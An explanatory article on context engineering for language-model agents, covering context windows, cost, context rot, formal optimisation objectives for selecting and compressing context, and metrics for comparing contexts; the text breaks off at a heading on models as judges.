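# Context engineering as an optimisation problem: selecting and assembling information for language-model agents

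## What a language model's context contains and why it has to be chosen

Context engineering is the practice of deciding what text a language model receives each time it runs. This text is the model's context. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow its context. Training gives the model general knowledge and then stops, so the context has to include anything particular to the job, such as a customer's question or the error message from a minute ago.

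The term "context engineering" dates from 2025, before which developers mostly spoke of prompt engineering. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was among its early supporters, with his post "+1 for 'context engineering' over 'prompt engineering'" (cited in Tessl's *Context Engineering*). That July, *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao et al., 2025) drew on more than 1,400 papers to present the subject as a discipline of its own that aims to optimise what a model receives.

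In September, Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* distinguished the two terms. It defines prompt engineering as methods for writing and organising instructions, and context engineering as strategies for "curating and maintaining the optimal set of tokens" while the model runs, including everything that reaches the model from outside the prompt. A developer can write a prompt once and reuse it, but a program has to choose the context again before every call to the model.

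### Tokens and the context window

Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers bill by the token. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account in one call. According to *Context windows* in Anthropic's developer documentation, the window has to hold the instructions, every earlier message, any documents and images, tool descriptions and the results of tool use. It also has to hold the model's answer and any reasoning the model writes first.

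Context windows have become large. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of 1 million tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has one of 1,050,000, according to its developer page. Up to 922,000 of GPT-6 Astra's tokens can be input, which is about 2,300 pages by Anthropic's token-to-page conversion.

The model keeps no record of earlier calls. In a conversation, the program calling the model resends the full history with each new message, so the input grows every turn. If the input alone exceeds the context window, Anthropic's API rejects the request.

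### The agent loop

Input grows fastest in agents, which Anthropic defines as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (LLM stands for large language model). A tool is a function that the surrounding program can run when the model asks for it, for example a web search or a command on a computer. Each pass through the loop has the same steps:

1. The program assembles the context from the instructions, the user's request and whatever else it has selected.
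2. It sends the context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use one or more tools.
3. The program runs those tools.
4. It adds the model's reply and the tool results to the history, and goes back to step 1.

The loop ends when the model returns a final answer, or when the program reaches a limit on steps or tokens. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, treat the history of such a run as a list of triples, one for each step. After $k$ steps the list is

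$$H_k = \big[(r_i, U_i, o_i)\big]_{i=1}^{k}$$

In the triple for step $i$, $r_i$ is the model's reasoning, $U_i$ is the set of tools it asked for, and $o_i$ is the observation, what the tools returned. Unless the program intervenes, the next call contains all $k$ triples.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why a test fails. The agent runs the test suite, which returns 4,000 tokens of output. It searches the code for a function name, opens three files, finds that two are unrelated to the fault, and edits the third. The irrelevant files stay in the history, and the model processes them again at every later step.

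Working agents therefore add context management to the loop. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that starts each turn by checking how full the window is. If little room remains, it shortens the older part of the history before continuing, a step developers call compaction.

### What competes for the space

An agent's context can draw on six kinds of material:

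- instructions, which set out the agent's role, its rules and the form of its output;
- retrieved knowledge, such as passages from manuals, web pages or source code;
- tool definitions, which describe what each tool does and what inputs it takes;
- memory, meaning notes that the agent kept from earlier sessions;
- the current state, which includes the conversation so far, recent tool results and progress on the plan;
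- the user's request.

The request is usually short, but the rest of the context can keep growing as developers add rules, tools and documents. Tool definitions take up room even in calls where the model uses no tool. Anthropic's engineers list bloated tool sets among the most common failures they see, because overlapping tools make it unclear which one the model should use.

For retrieved knowledge, many applications rely on top-k retrieval. An embedding model, a smaller network that turns text into a list of numbers, converts every stored passage into a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meaning get similar vectors. When a query $q$ arrives, the program converts it too, and scores each passage $d$ by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

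$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

It then puts the $k$ highest-scoring passages into the context, with $k$ often between 5 and 20. The method is fast and simple, but the score measures resemblance to the query, which is only a rough guide to whether a passage will help the model answer. The method also scores each passage separately, so with $k = 5$ it can select five near-copies of the same paragraph.

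Agents can also look things up as they go. Anthropic's engineers describe a "just in time" approach in which the context holds only references, such as file paths and web links, and the model loads the content with a tool when it needs it. This keeps the context small, but it is slower than retrieving in advance, and without good guidance an agent can waste its context on fruitless searches. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, combines the two approaches. It loads a file of standing instructions at the start and searches for other files as it works.

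### Price and delay

Cost is one reason for developers to select documents themselves rather than give the model every document that might matter, which a million-token window often has room for. Anthropic ended its surcharge on long requests for two models in March 2026 (*1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*). All its million-token models except the small Claude Haiku 5.5 now have standard pricing at any length, but the cost still rises in proportion to the input. At the $8 per million input tokens given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, an input of 9,000 tokens costs about 7 cents and one of 900,000 tokens costs $7.20.

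OpenAI charges higher rates when the input is long. For GPT-6 Astra, the price per million tokens rises from $10 to $20 for input and from $50 to $75 for output. An input of the maximum length costs about $18, not including output.

The agent loop multiplies these sums, because each call sends the history again. If the first context has $B$ tokens and every step adds $d$ more, then over $k$ calls the model processes

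$$N = kB + d\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

input tokens. An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 3,000 per step never has more than 167,000 tokens in its context over 50 calls, yet it processes 4.7 million in total, which would cost about $37 at Fable 5.2's standard rate. A prompt cache, the provider's store of text it has already processed, removes most of this cost by cutting the rate for repeated text to $0.20 per million, provided that the opening of the context stays unchanged.

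Long inputs also take longer to process. *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026) timed two older open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen1.5-14B, on inputs of up to 15,000 words. The time per answer rose non-linearly with input length, and the models spent most of that time processing the input before producing any output. Newer hardware and models will give different timings, but they still have to process the input first.

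### Context rot

A longer context costs more and takes longer to process, and it often does not give a better answer. Context rot is the fall in a model's output quality as its context grows, even when everything fits in the window. The company Chroma brought the term into use in 2025 with a study of 18 leading models. Its researchers argued that the usual test, needle in a haystack, was too easy. The test asks the model to find one sentence hidden in a long text, which mostly requires matching words. Results got worse when the question and the hidden sentence shared no wording.

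Anthropic's engineers attribute the problem partly to how language models are built and trained. Most current models are transformers, which relate every token to every other, making $n^2$ pairs for $n$ tokens, and their training texts are more often short than long. The engineers expect performance to decline gradually, not suddenly, as the context grows.

The newest models have closed much of the gap, at least for finding information in the context. OpenAI's launch announcement for *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026 included results on MRCR v2, a test that places eight near-identical requests in a long conversation and asks for the reply to a particular one. The model's near-perfect scores prompted the software developer Simon Willison to write in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the continuing difficulties with long contexts. Performance has held up less well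 on tasks that combine many parts of the input, such as GraphWalks, which fills the context with the connections of a network and asks the model to trace paths through it. Agentpedia, a website for developers, relayed Anthropic's GraphWalks scores for two Claude models from earlier in 2026.

| Test | Model | Shorter input | Longer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, eight needles | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256K–512K tokens) | 73.8% (512K–1M tokens) |
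| MRCR v2, eight needles | GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256K–512K tokens) | 96.3% (512K–1M tokens) |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search (F1) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256K tokens) | 68.1 (1M tokens) |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search (F1) | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256K tokens) | 79.4 (1M tokens) |

Because the two tests cover different models, some of the contrast may come from GPT-6 Astra being newer. Among models that developers can run themselves, accuracy losses are larger and start earlier. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents, and the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy as the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3 points, and one model lost nothing.

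A passage's position in the context matters less than it once did. In 2023 researchers found that models answered worse when the document they needed was in the middle of the input than when it was near either end, an effect they called "lost in the middle". Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with 20 documents per question, testing the useful one in five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4's gap widened to 6.2 points in Arabic. Position had almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

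Position still matters a great deal when the surrounding text resembles the task. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of a long context and filled the rest with other problems and their solutions. At 64,000 tokens, the model MiMo-v2-Flash scored 96% with the problem at the end and 8% with it in the middle. Three of the four newer models in the study scored within 6 points across the two positions. But when the filler consisted of unanswered problems, all four lost between 16 and 56 points at some context length. Each condition had 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but these are far larger. Among the five older models, 76% of errors in the middle position matched the answer to one of the filler problems.

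This suggests that the kind of text in a context can do more damage than the amount. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this by holding length fixed and changing only the filler. The context contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to supply the code. With neutral filler, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept at least 96% accuracy up to 32,000 tokens. When sentences of the same form as the code sentence replaced the neutral filler, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above. Sentences that gave the river a different code caused nearly all of the harm.

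The explanation lies in how a transformer distributes attention, the weight it gives to each earlier token when it predicts the next one. If the evidence has a relevance score of $s$ and the other $n$ tokens have scores $t_1$ to $t_n$, then the evidence receives the share

$$a^* = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{t_j - s}}$$

so every token that scores close to the evidence, or above it, takes a large part of the attention away. Suppose the evidence scores 5. A thousand unrelated tokens that score −4 each leave it 89% of the attention, while just three rivals that also score 5 leave it 25%. Across 126,473 trials on five models, $\log(1/a^*)$ accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, and the logarithm of length accounted for 2% to 8%.

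Liu's evidence is correlational and comes from one artificial task on models of at most 3 billion parameters, so it is not enough to draw conclusions about frontier models. Length alone can also reduce accuracy. On general-knowledge questions, padding the input with blank space to 4,096 tokens cut one model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%.

Long contexts are especially a problem for agents, because much of what builds up in their history is their own earlier attempts at the same task. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which enlarges an agent's working environment while keeping the task the same, most models, including frontier ones, did sharply worse as the context grew. Xia and colleagues studied how such failures happen in four leading open models answering difficult web-search questions. On the BrowseComp benchmark, GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its runs by giving up or by returning a wrong answer that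 it had marked as uncertain in its reasoning. None of those runs had filled the context window.

Hard questions also produce long runs, so a run's length may partly reflect the question's difficulty. But the same endings were common among failures on questions that the model usually got right. Among runs of similar length, they generally became more frequent as the share of steps without progress rose. Telling the model to keep searching, with the failed attempts still in its context, only lowered GLM-4.7's rate from 58.2% to 57.8%.

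## Stating the choice of context as an optimisation problem

An optimisation problem has a quantity to maximise, a set of options and limits on the choice. Mei and colleagues formulated context engineering this way in their 2025 survey. Their equations are a useful starting point, partly because of what they leave out.

### The objective for a single call

A language model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability to each possible output $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, one token at a time, given its context $C$:

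$$P_\theta(Y \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C)$$

A developer who rents a model cannot change $\theta$, so the context is the main way to influence the output. In prompt engineering, $C$ is one fixed piece of text. Mei and colleagues build it from parts:

$$C = \mathcal{A}(c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n)$$

The parts $c_1$ to $c_n$ are the six kinds of material described above, from instructions to the user's request. The assembly function $\mathcal{A}$ formats each part and joins them together. Other functions supply the parts: one retrieves passages, for example, and another filters them. With $\mathcal{F}$ standing for the whole collection of functions, context engineering is the search for the best collection:

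$$\mathcal{F}^* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\text{Reward}\big(P_\theta(Y \mid C_{\mathcal{F}}(\tau)),\, Y^*_\tau\big)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |C| \le L_{\max}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\tau$ is one task, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the distribution of tasks that the system will meet;
- $C_{\mathcal{F}}(\tau)$ is the context that the functions build for that task;
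- $Y^*_\tau$ is the ideal output for the task;
- Reward is a score for how well the model's output matches the ideal one;
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks, and $\arg\max$ picks the functions with the highest average;
- $|C|$ is the length of the context in tokens, and $L_{\max}$ is the longest context the model accepts.

Suppose a company that makes internet routers runs a support assistant. One version of $\mathcal{F}$ retrieves five passages from the manuals for each question, and another retrieves twenty. If the assistant answers 82% of questions correctly with the first version and 78% with the second, the first is better by this objective, even though both contexts fit in the window.

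The developer chooses a procedure, which produces a different context for each question. The procedure that is best on average may do badly on some questions. It may also stop being the best when the mix of questions changes, for instance after the company launches a new router.

$L_{\max}$ should be smaller than the context window, because the window must also hold the model's answer. The formula doesn't penalise length below this limit, so two contexts that lead to equally good answers score the same, even if one is a hundred times as long as the other.

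### The ideal output is unknown at run time

When a customer asks a new question, the program does not have $Y^*$, so it cannot calculate the objective before the live call. The objective is instead a way to compare procedures in advance, on tasks with known answers.

The program can instead calculate a surrogate objective, a score that takes less computation, such as a passage's similarity to the query. The result depends on how closely the surrogate follows the true reward. The position paper *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) explains that a close match is hard to achieve because the value of a selection is counterfactual. It is the difference between what happens with one context and what would have happened with another, and neither has happened before the call.

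Many tasks also have no single ideal output. A programmer can fix a bug in several ways, all of which may pass the test suite. Replacing $\text{Reward}(\cdot, Y^*_\tau)$ with a score $R(Y, \tau)$ that depends only on the output and the task covers these cases. The test result still comes too late to help choose the context that produced the fix, but the developer can use it to improve the procedure.

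### Mutual information assumes an ideal reader

For the retrieval step, Mei and colleagues propose a more specific criterion. The program should retrieve the knowledge that has the most mutual information with the ideal answer, given the query:

$$\text{Retrieve}^* = \arg\max_{\text{Retrieve}} \; I(Y^*; c_{\text{know}} \mid c_{\text{query}})$$

Mutual information is the amount by which one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Writing $q$ for the query and $K$ for the retrieved passages,

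$$I(Y^*; K \mid q) = H(Y^* \mid q) - H(Y^* \mid q, K)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a question has four equally likely answers, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A passage that settles the question is worth 2 bits, and a passage that rules out two of the answers is worth 1.

This improves on similarity because it gives no value to a passage that repeats the question's words without helping to answer it, or to a second copy of a passage already in the context.

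The weakness is that mutual information never falls when the program adds an item. Let $D$ be one more document. The chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(Y^*; K, D \mid q) = I(Y^*; K \mid q) + I(Y^*; D \mid q, K) \;\ge\; I(Y^*; K \mid q)$$

because the term for $D$ cannot be negative. At worst, an irrelevant manual leaves the total unchanged. Without a length limit, the whole library would always be among the best contexts. The criterion describes an ideal reader, who extracts everything useful from a text and ignores the rest, so it has no way to express distraction.

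Actual models do get distracted, as the experiments on context rot showed. *Back to the Question* (2026) tested models on questions about one image among several. Identifying the correct image recovered at most a quarter of the accuracy lost to the extra images, while removing the other images after a correct selection restored all of it. Removing images improved the answers even though, by the chain rule, it can never add information.

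Mutual information is also unchanged by any rewriting that a reader could in principle reverse, such as reordering the passages or even encrypting them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an opponent's encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but are useless to someone who cannot decrypt them. A summary also cannot have more mutual information with the answer than the passages it came from, so on this criterion its only benefit is that it saves space.

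Some researchers state the assumption explicitly. *Directed Information γ-covering* (2025) defines the information in a passage relative to a reference distribution, which it calls the "ideal" language model.

The 2020 theory of usable information replaces the ideal reader with a limited one. It measures uncertainty using only a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is able to apply. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the definition, which for the passages $K$ and the answer $Y^*$ is

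$$\text{usable information} = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y^*) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y^* \mid K)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the uncertainty left to the best predictor in the family. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information. For a single input and answer, the corresponding quantity can be negative, which means that the model would do better to ignore the input.

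The gap between the ideal reader and one particular model has an exact form. If the measure of quality is the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer, then the average gain from adding $D$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(Y^* \mid q, K, D) - \log P_\theta(Y^* \mid q, K)\big] = I(Y^*; D \mid q, K) - \big(\varepsilon_{K,D} - \varepsilon_K\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon_K$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and the correct ones when the context contains $K$. It measures how badly the model uses the information it has. The first term on the right is the new information in $D$, and the bracketed term is the extra error that $D$ causes. An item does harm when the extra error is larger than the new information.

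Suppose $D$ is a manual for the wrong router, with no bearing on the question. Its mutual information with the answer is 0, so the first term is zero. If adding $D$ lowers the model's probability for the right answer from 0.9 to 0.3, its value is about −1.6 bits.

### Separating the choice from the uncertainty

Mei and colleagues also give a Bayesian version, meant to handle uncertainty about what the model needs. It begins with a probability for each possible context, given the query and everything else the system has on record:

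$$P(C \mid c_{\text{query}}, \dots) \propto P(c_{\text{query}} \mid C) \cdot P(C \mid \text{History}, \text{World})$$

The program then picks the context with the highest expected reward, weighted by that probability:

$$C^* = \arg\max_C \int P(Y \mid C, c_{\text{query}}) \cdot \text{Reward}(Y, Y^*) \, dY \; \cdot \; P(C \mid c_{\text{query}}, \dots)$$

The difficulty is that $C$ is both the program's choice and a random variable. But there is no uncertainty about a context the program has assembled itself, only about the world, such as which router the customer owns.

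The double role can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose context A has an expected reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.2, and context B has an expected reward of 0.6 and a probability of 0.4. The formula scores A at 0.18 and B at 0.24, so it selects B, although A leads to better answers. A more generous reading takes the probability as the chance that the passages in $C$ are the relevant ones, but the formula then counts relevance twice, because relevant passages already raise the expected reward. The unknown $Y^*$ also remains inside the integral.

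Standard decision theory avoids the problem by giving the unknown facts their own symbol. Let $z$ be the facts that the program does not know, and $e$ the evidence it has. Then

$$C^* = \arg\max_C \sum_z P(z \mid e) \; \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid C)}\big[R(Y, z)\big]$$

Consider a customer who does not mention which version of the router's software is installed. Past records suggest a 70% chance of the old version and a 30% chance of the new one. With the matching manual in its context, the model succeeds 90% of the time, and with the wrong manual 10%. With both manuals it sometimes mixes them up, and succeeds 80% of the time. The expected rewards are:

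- old manual only: $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$;
- new manual only: $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.34$;
- both manuals: 0.80.

The program should include both manuals. Asking the customer first and then loading the matching manual would be better still, giving 0.90. Asking is worthwhile as long as the penalty for delay and annoyance is less than 0.10 on the same scale. This version keeps the main attraction of the Bayesian approach, that the program can weigh the value of finding out more before it answers.

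### Extending the objective to many steps

Asking first and then answering takes two steps, but an agent may take dozens, and each step needs a context. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote an objective for this case in *ACON*, while developing a way to compress agents' histories.

They model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of acting with incomplete information. The environment has a true state, such as the contents of a set of files and email accounts. The agent sees only observations, the results of its own actions. Each action changes the state, and the reward depends on the state at the end. A compressor shortens the history and the latest observation before the agent reads them. The aim is to find the compressor settings $\psi$ that achieve

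$$\max_{\psi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{R}(s_T(\psi))\big] - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{C}(h'_{t-1}, o'_t)\Big], \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

where $s_T$ is the final state after $T$ steps, $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward for reaching it, $h'_{t-1}$ and $o'_t$ are the compressed history and observation at step $t$, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the cost of processing them, typically in proportion to their length. The settings $\psi$ include the compressor's own parameters and its written guidelines. The agent stays as it is.

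The number $\lambda$ is the reward subtracted for each dollar of cost. If a completed task earns a reward of 1 and is worth \$10 to the company, $\lambda$ should be 0.1. A method that raises the success rate from 70% to 74% and adds \$0.50 per task then changes the score by $0.04 - 0.05 = -0.01$, so it is not worth using. If the task were worth \$20, $\lambda$ would be 0.05 and the change would be $0.04 - 0.025 = 0.015$.

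*ContextBudget* (2026) uses a hard limit on tokens instead of a penalty for using them. During training, only runs that stay within the token budget contribute reward, and the budget gets tighter as training goes on. A limit is the natural choice for the context window, because exceeding it makes the call fail, while a penalty suits money, because spending a little more is only a little worse.

Researchers also differ on which model chooses the context. In *Escaping the Context Bottleneck* (2026), one model manages the context and another, which the researchers leave unchanged, carries out the task. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026), a single model does both, and at each step it can use an ordinary tool, give its answer, or remove part of its own context.

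The steps depend on one another, whoever chooses the context. The context at step 5 affects the agent's action, which determines the next observation, and that observation becomes part of the context at step 6. Comparing two contexts for step 5 on a fixed record of a past run therefore misses much of the difference between them.

*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports this dependence in an experiment that deleted parts of an agent's old reasoning but kept its actions, tool calls and observations. Across 260 office-type tasks, the average reward rose from 0.699 to 0.718, while input tokens fell by 25.5% and output tokens by 14.4%. The method removed only text that the agent had already written, so the fall in output tokens shows that the deletions changed what the agent did next. The change in total computation was therefore not proportional to the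 amount deleted.

A shorter context at each step can also make the task longer. *T1* (2026), on training agents to work in a computer terminal, describes a training run in which mismatched settings caused 98.3% of attempts at a full summary to fail. The system then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work they had already finished, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. To account for this effect, the objective adds up cost over the whole run.

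### Finding which context earned the reward

The reward arrives only once, at the end of a task, after many choices of context. Working out how much each choice contributed is the credit assignment problem, which Kang and colleagues list among the reasons their objective is hard to optimise. Other reasons they give are that there is no correct compression to learn from and that running an agent through whole tasks is expensive.

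*HiMPO* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs that both end in a wrong answer. In the first, a search tool returns wrong evidence and the agent records it accurately in its memory. In the second, the tool returns the right evidence but the agent omits a key fact when it writes the memory. Only the second run shows a fault in the memory, but a method that learns from the final outcome alone would penalise both equally.

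Their remedy is to score each memory update separately. Let $m_{t-1}$ be the memory before the update, $m_t$ the memory after it, $x_t$ the rest of the context, and $z^*$ the correct final answer. The score is

$$\Delta_t = S(x_t, m_t, z^*) - S(x_t, m_{t-1}, z^*)$$

where $S$ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the correct answer. In the first run, the misleading evidence is in $x_t$ whichever memory the model reads, so a memory that repeats it changes little and $\Delta_t$ stays near zero. On a test of question answering with compressed memory, training with this signal raised exact-match accuracy by 2.2 percentage points over an earlier method. The calculation needs the correct answer, so it is available in training but not in use.

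Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, trained a small model to edit the context of a larger agent that they could not retrain. They supplemented the final reward with penalties that are easier to compute. One applies when the edited context is too long, and another when the agent makes the same tool call twice in a row, which suggests that an edit removed something the agent still needed.

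On web-search questions, using a small model trained to manage the agent's context raised average accuracy over four agents from 24.2% to 33.6%. The same small model without training lowered it to 22.0%. The trained versions kept more of the raw history when working with stronger agents and compressed more when working with weaker ones. For the small model, the agent is part of the environment, so changing the agent changes the problem. Consistent with this, a trained manager transferred best between agents of similar ability.

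Credit assignment also needs a record of where information came from. *ECHO* (2026) points out that once a summary has replaced the original turns, a learning algorithm can no longer identify which observations supported a successful answer.

### Omissions that the agent cannot undo

A poor context in a single call spoils one answer, but in a long task the agent may need an item at step 40 that was removed at step 10.

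*Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that inspects several files and decides that a certain function is causing a test to fail. The agent applies a fix and shortens its history to a note that it has found the cause. The note may be a fair summary at that point, but if the test still fails, the agent no longer has the evidence behind its conclusion and cannot check where its reasoning went wrong.

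In some environments, an agent can recover information that was left out of its context. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) examined AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent can look up earlier information again. At moderate budgets, cutting off the oldest part of the history remained competitive with summaries there, although it discarded most of the record. Missing facts were only part of the problem with summaries. The researchers suspected that a summary can also give the agent a distorted picture of its progress, but their experiments could not fully separate this from other causes.

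A program can make an omission reversible by saving a copy of what it leaves out. The agents in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* can either delete material or archive it to a file that they can read again later.

Whether an agent should keep a tool result can depend on whether it can fetch the result again. Suppose a result of 3,000 tokens would stay in the context for 40 more steps. The model would process 120,000 extra tokens, which cost 2.4 cents at Fable 5.2's cached rate of \$0.20 per million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance the agent will need the result again. If losing it would ruin a task worth \$5, the expected loss is 5 cents, and the agent should keep it. If the agent can fetch it again for 3 cents, the expected loss is 0.03 cents, and the agent should drop it. This calculation leaves out any distraction the result would cause, which is another reason to drop results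 that are easy to recover.

### Other statements of the goal

Most descriptions of the goal that are shorter than these equations leave something undecided. Anthropic advises developers to find the "smallest possible set of high-signal tokens" that maximises the likelihood of the desired outcome. A developer cannot minimise length and maximise success together unless one takes priority. If success always comes first, a gain of a tenth of a percentage point would justify another 100,000 tokens. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how large a gain must be to justify added length.

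*The Root Theorem of Context Engineering* (2026) holds that the governing objective is to maximise the ratio of signal to tokens. A ratio tends to favour very short contexts. Suppose that a 200-token error message raises a coding agent's chance of success from 10% to 50%, and that adding an 1,800-token source file raises it to 90%. The message alone adds 0.2 percentage points per token and the two together add 0.04, so the ratio favours leaving out the file, even though the file adds 40 points. *TokenPilot* (2026) also maximises a ratio, dividing usefulness by a cost that counts cached tokens at a discount. Ratios work better for ranking items that are then added in order until a fixed budget is full.

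Another way to state the goal is as a balance between completeness and conciseness. A complete context has everything the current decision requires, and a concise one has nothing else. The two conflict because the program does not know in advance which items the model will need, so adding a doubtful item makes the context more likely to be complete but less likely to be concise. The conflict would remain even with an unlimited window, since irrelevant text can mislead the model at any length. Developers can use the two criteria as a checklist for reviewing a context, but the criteria do not determine when to stop adding items. To decide that, the developer needs to know how much omissions and distractions would each harm the results, and both depend on the answering model.

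Qiu's formulation is the closest to a complete one. The system chooses contexts to maximise expected task utility minus the costs of context, including storage, retrieval, delay and maintenance. The value of a context $c$ is its advantage over a stated baseline $b$:

$$V_{\text{eff}}(c; b) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid b]$$

where $U$ is the utility of the whole run, and the two averages come from deliberately swapping one context for the other with everything else held fixed. Qiu also distinguishes four ways for information to fail to help. In the router example, the company may never have stored the right manual (availability), a summary may have dropped the crucial exception (fidelity), the retriever may have passed over the right page (selection), or the model may have had the page and not used it (utilisation). All four lead to the same low reward, but each needs a different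 repair.

Some definitions of context engineering are too broad to optimise. *Context Engineering 2.0* (Hua, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a mapping from raw information and a task to a function that processes the information. The paper describes its purpose as reducing entropy, that is, turning ambiguous human intentions into a form that a machine can understand. This definition covers computing since the 1990s as well as language models, but the formula contains no reward and no budget, so it gives no way to rank contexts.

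### The parts to fix before optimising

Before optimising, a developer has to define the decision variables (what the program may change), the objective, the constraints, and the information available when the choice is made. The available information limits the choice of objective. An objective that needs the correct answer can guide development, but a live system needs one it can calculate from the query and the stored material.

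Papers on narrower problems specify the four parts in their own ways. *AdaGReS* (2025) covers choosing passages under a token budget. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) covers choosing standing instructions, and *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers contexts that a language model writes for itself from examples.

| Formulation | Decision variables | Objective | Constraints | Information available |
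|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | Functions that build the context | Average reward over tasks | Maximum context length | Tasks with known ideal outputs |
| Kang and colleagues | The compressor's parameters and guidelines | Final reward minus $\lambda$ times the total context cost | None in the objective; cost has a price | Results of complete runs |
| *AdaGReS* | Which passages to include | Relevance to the query minus redundancy | Token budget | Similarity scores, at run time |
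| *TokenPilot* | How to transform the history | Usefulness divided by cache-aware cost | None; cost is in the ratio | Estimated usefulness of each message, and which tokens are in the cache |
| Liu and colleagues | Which instructions to load in every session | Value of the instructions the agent follows, minus their token cost | Token budget | Records of past sessions, which mostly show the effects of instructions already loaded |
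| Zhang and colleagues | The text of a reusable context | Performance on a dataset | None stated | Example queries with correct responses |

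## Measuring whether one context is better than another

The objectives in the previous section all contain a reward, which a developer must measure to compare two contexts. The most direct way is to run the answering model on both contexts and score its answers. Scoring the context itself, before the model answers, takes less compute but can favour the worse context.

### Scoring the output

For questions with short answers, the strictest score is exact match. A scoring program removes differences in capitals and punctuation, then awards 1 if the model's answer is the same as the reference answer and 0 if it is not. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the model's answer has $m$ words, the reference answer has $r$, and they have $s$ in common, then

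$$F_1 = \frac{2s}{m + r}$$

Suppose the correct answer is "hold the reset button for ten seconds". The answer "hold reset for ten seconds" gets 0 for exact match and an F1 of 0.83. The wrong answer "hold the reset button for two seconds" gets a higher F1, 0.86. Average F1 over many questions is more trustworthy than the score on any one of them.

An agent's usual score is whether it completed the task. In programming, a computer can often check this. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, counts a problem as solved when the agent's changes pass automated tests.

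The same agent may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, therefore recommend reporting two more figures alongside the average success rate. If an agent solves a task in $c$ of $m$ runs, then for $k$ attempts chosen at random from those runs,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{m-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

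Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. One coding agent solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench problems on an average attempt, while its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. Pass@k is more useful for a developer who can test each attempt and try again. A company whose customers each get one answer needs consistency, which pass^k measures.

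The scoring rule can change which context scores higher. *CoRA-Bench* (Pardawala, Sukhani and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of cutting long documents down to a token budget. On 75 questions about financial reports, a model graded each answer out of 100. Two of the methods, one matching words and the other matching meaning, each earned a perfect grade on 69.3% of the questions. Their average grades were 81.1 for word matching and 84.4 for meaning, so on these results matching meaning is better only if a nearly correct answer is useful to the user.

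### Models as judges

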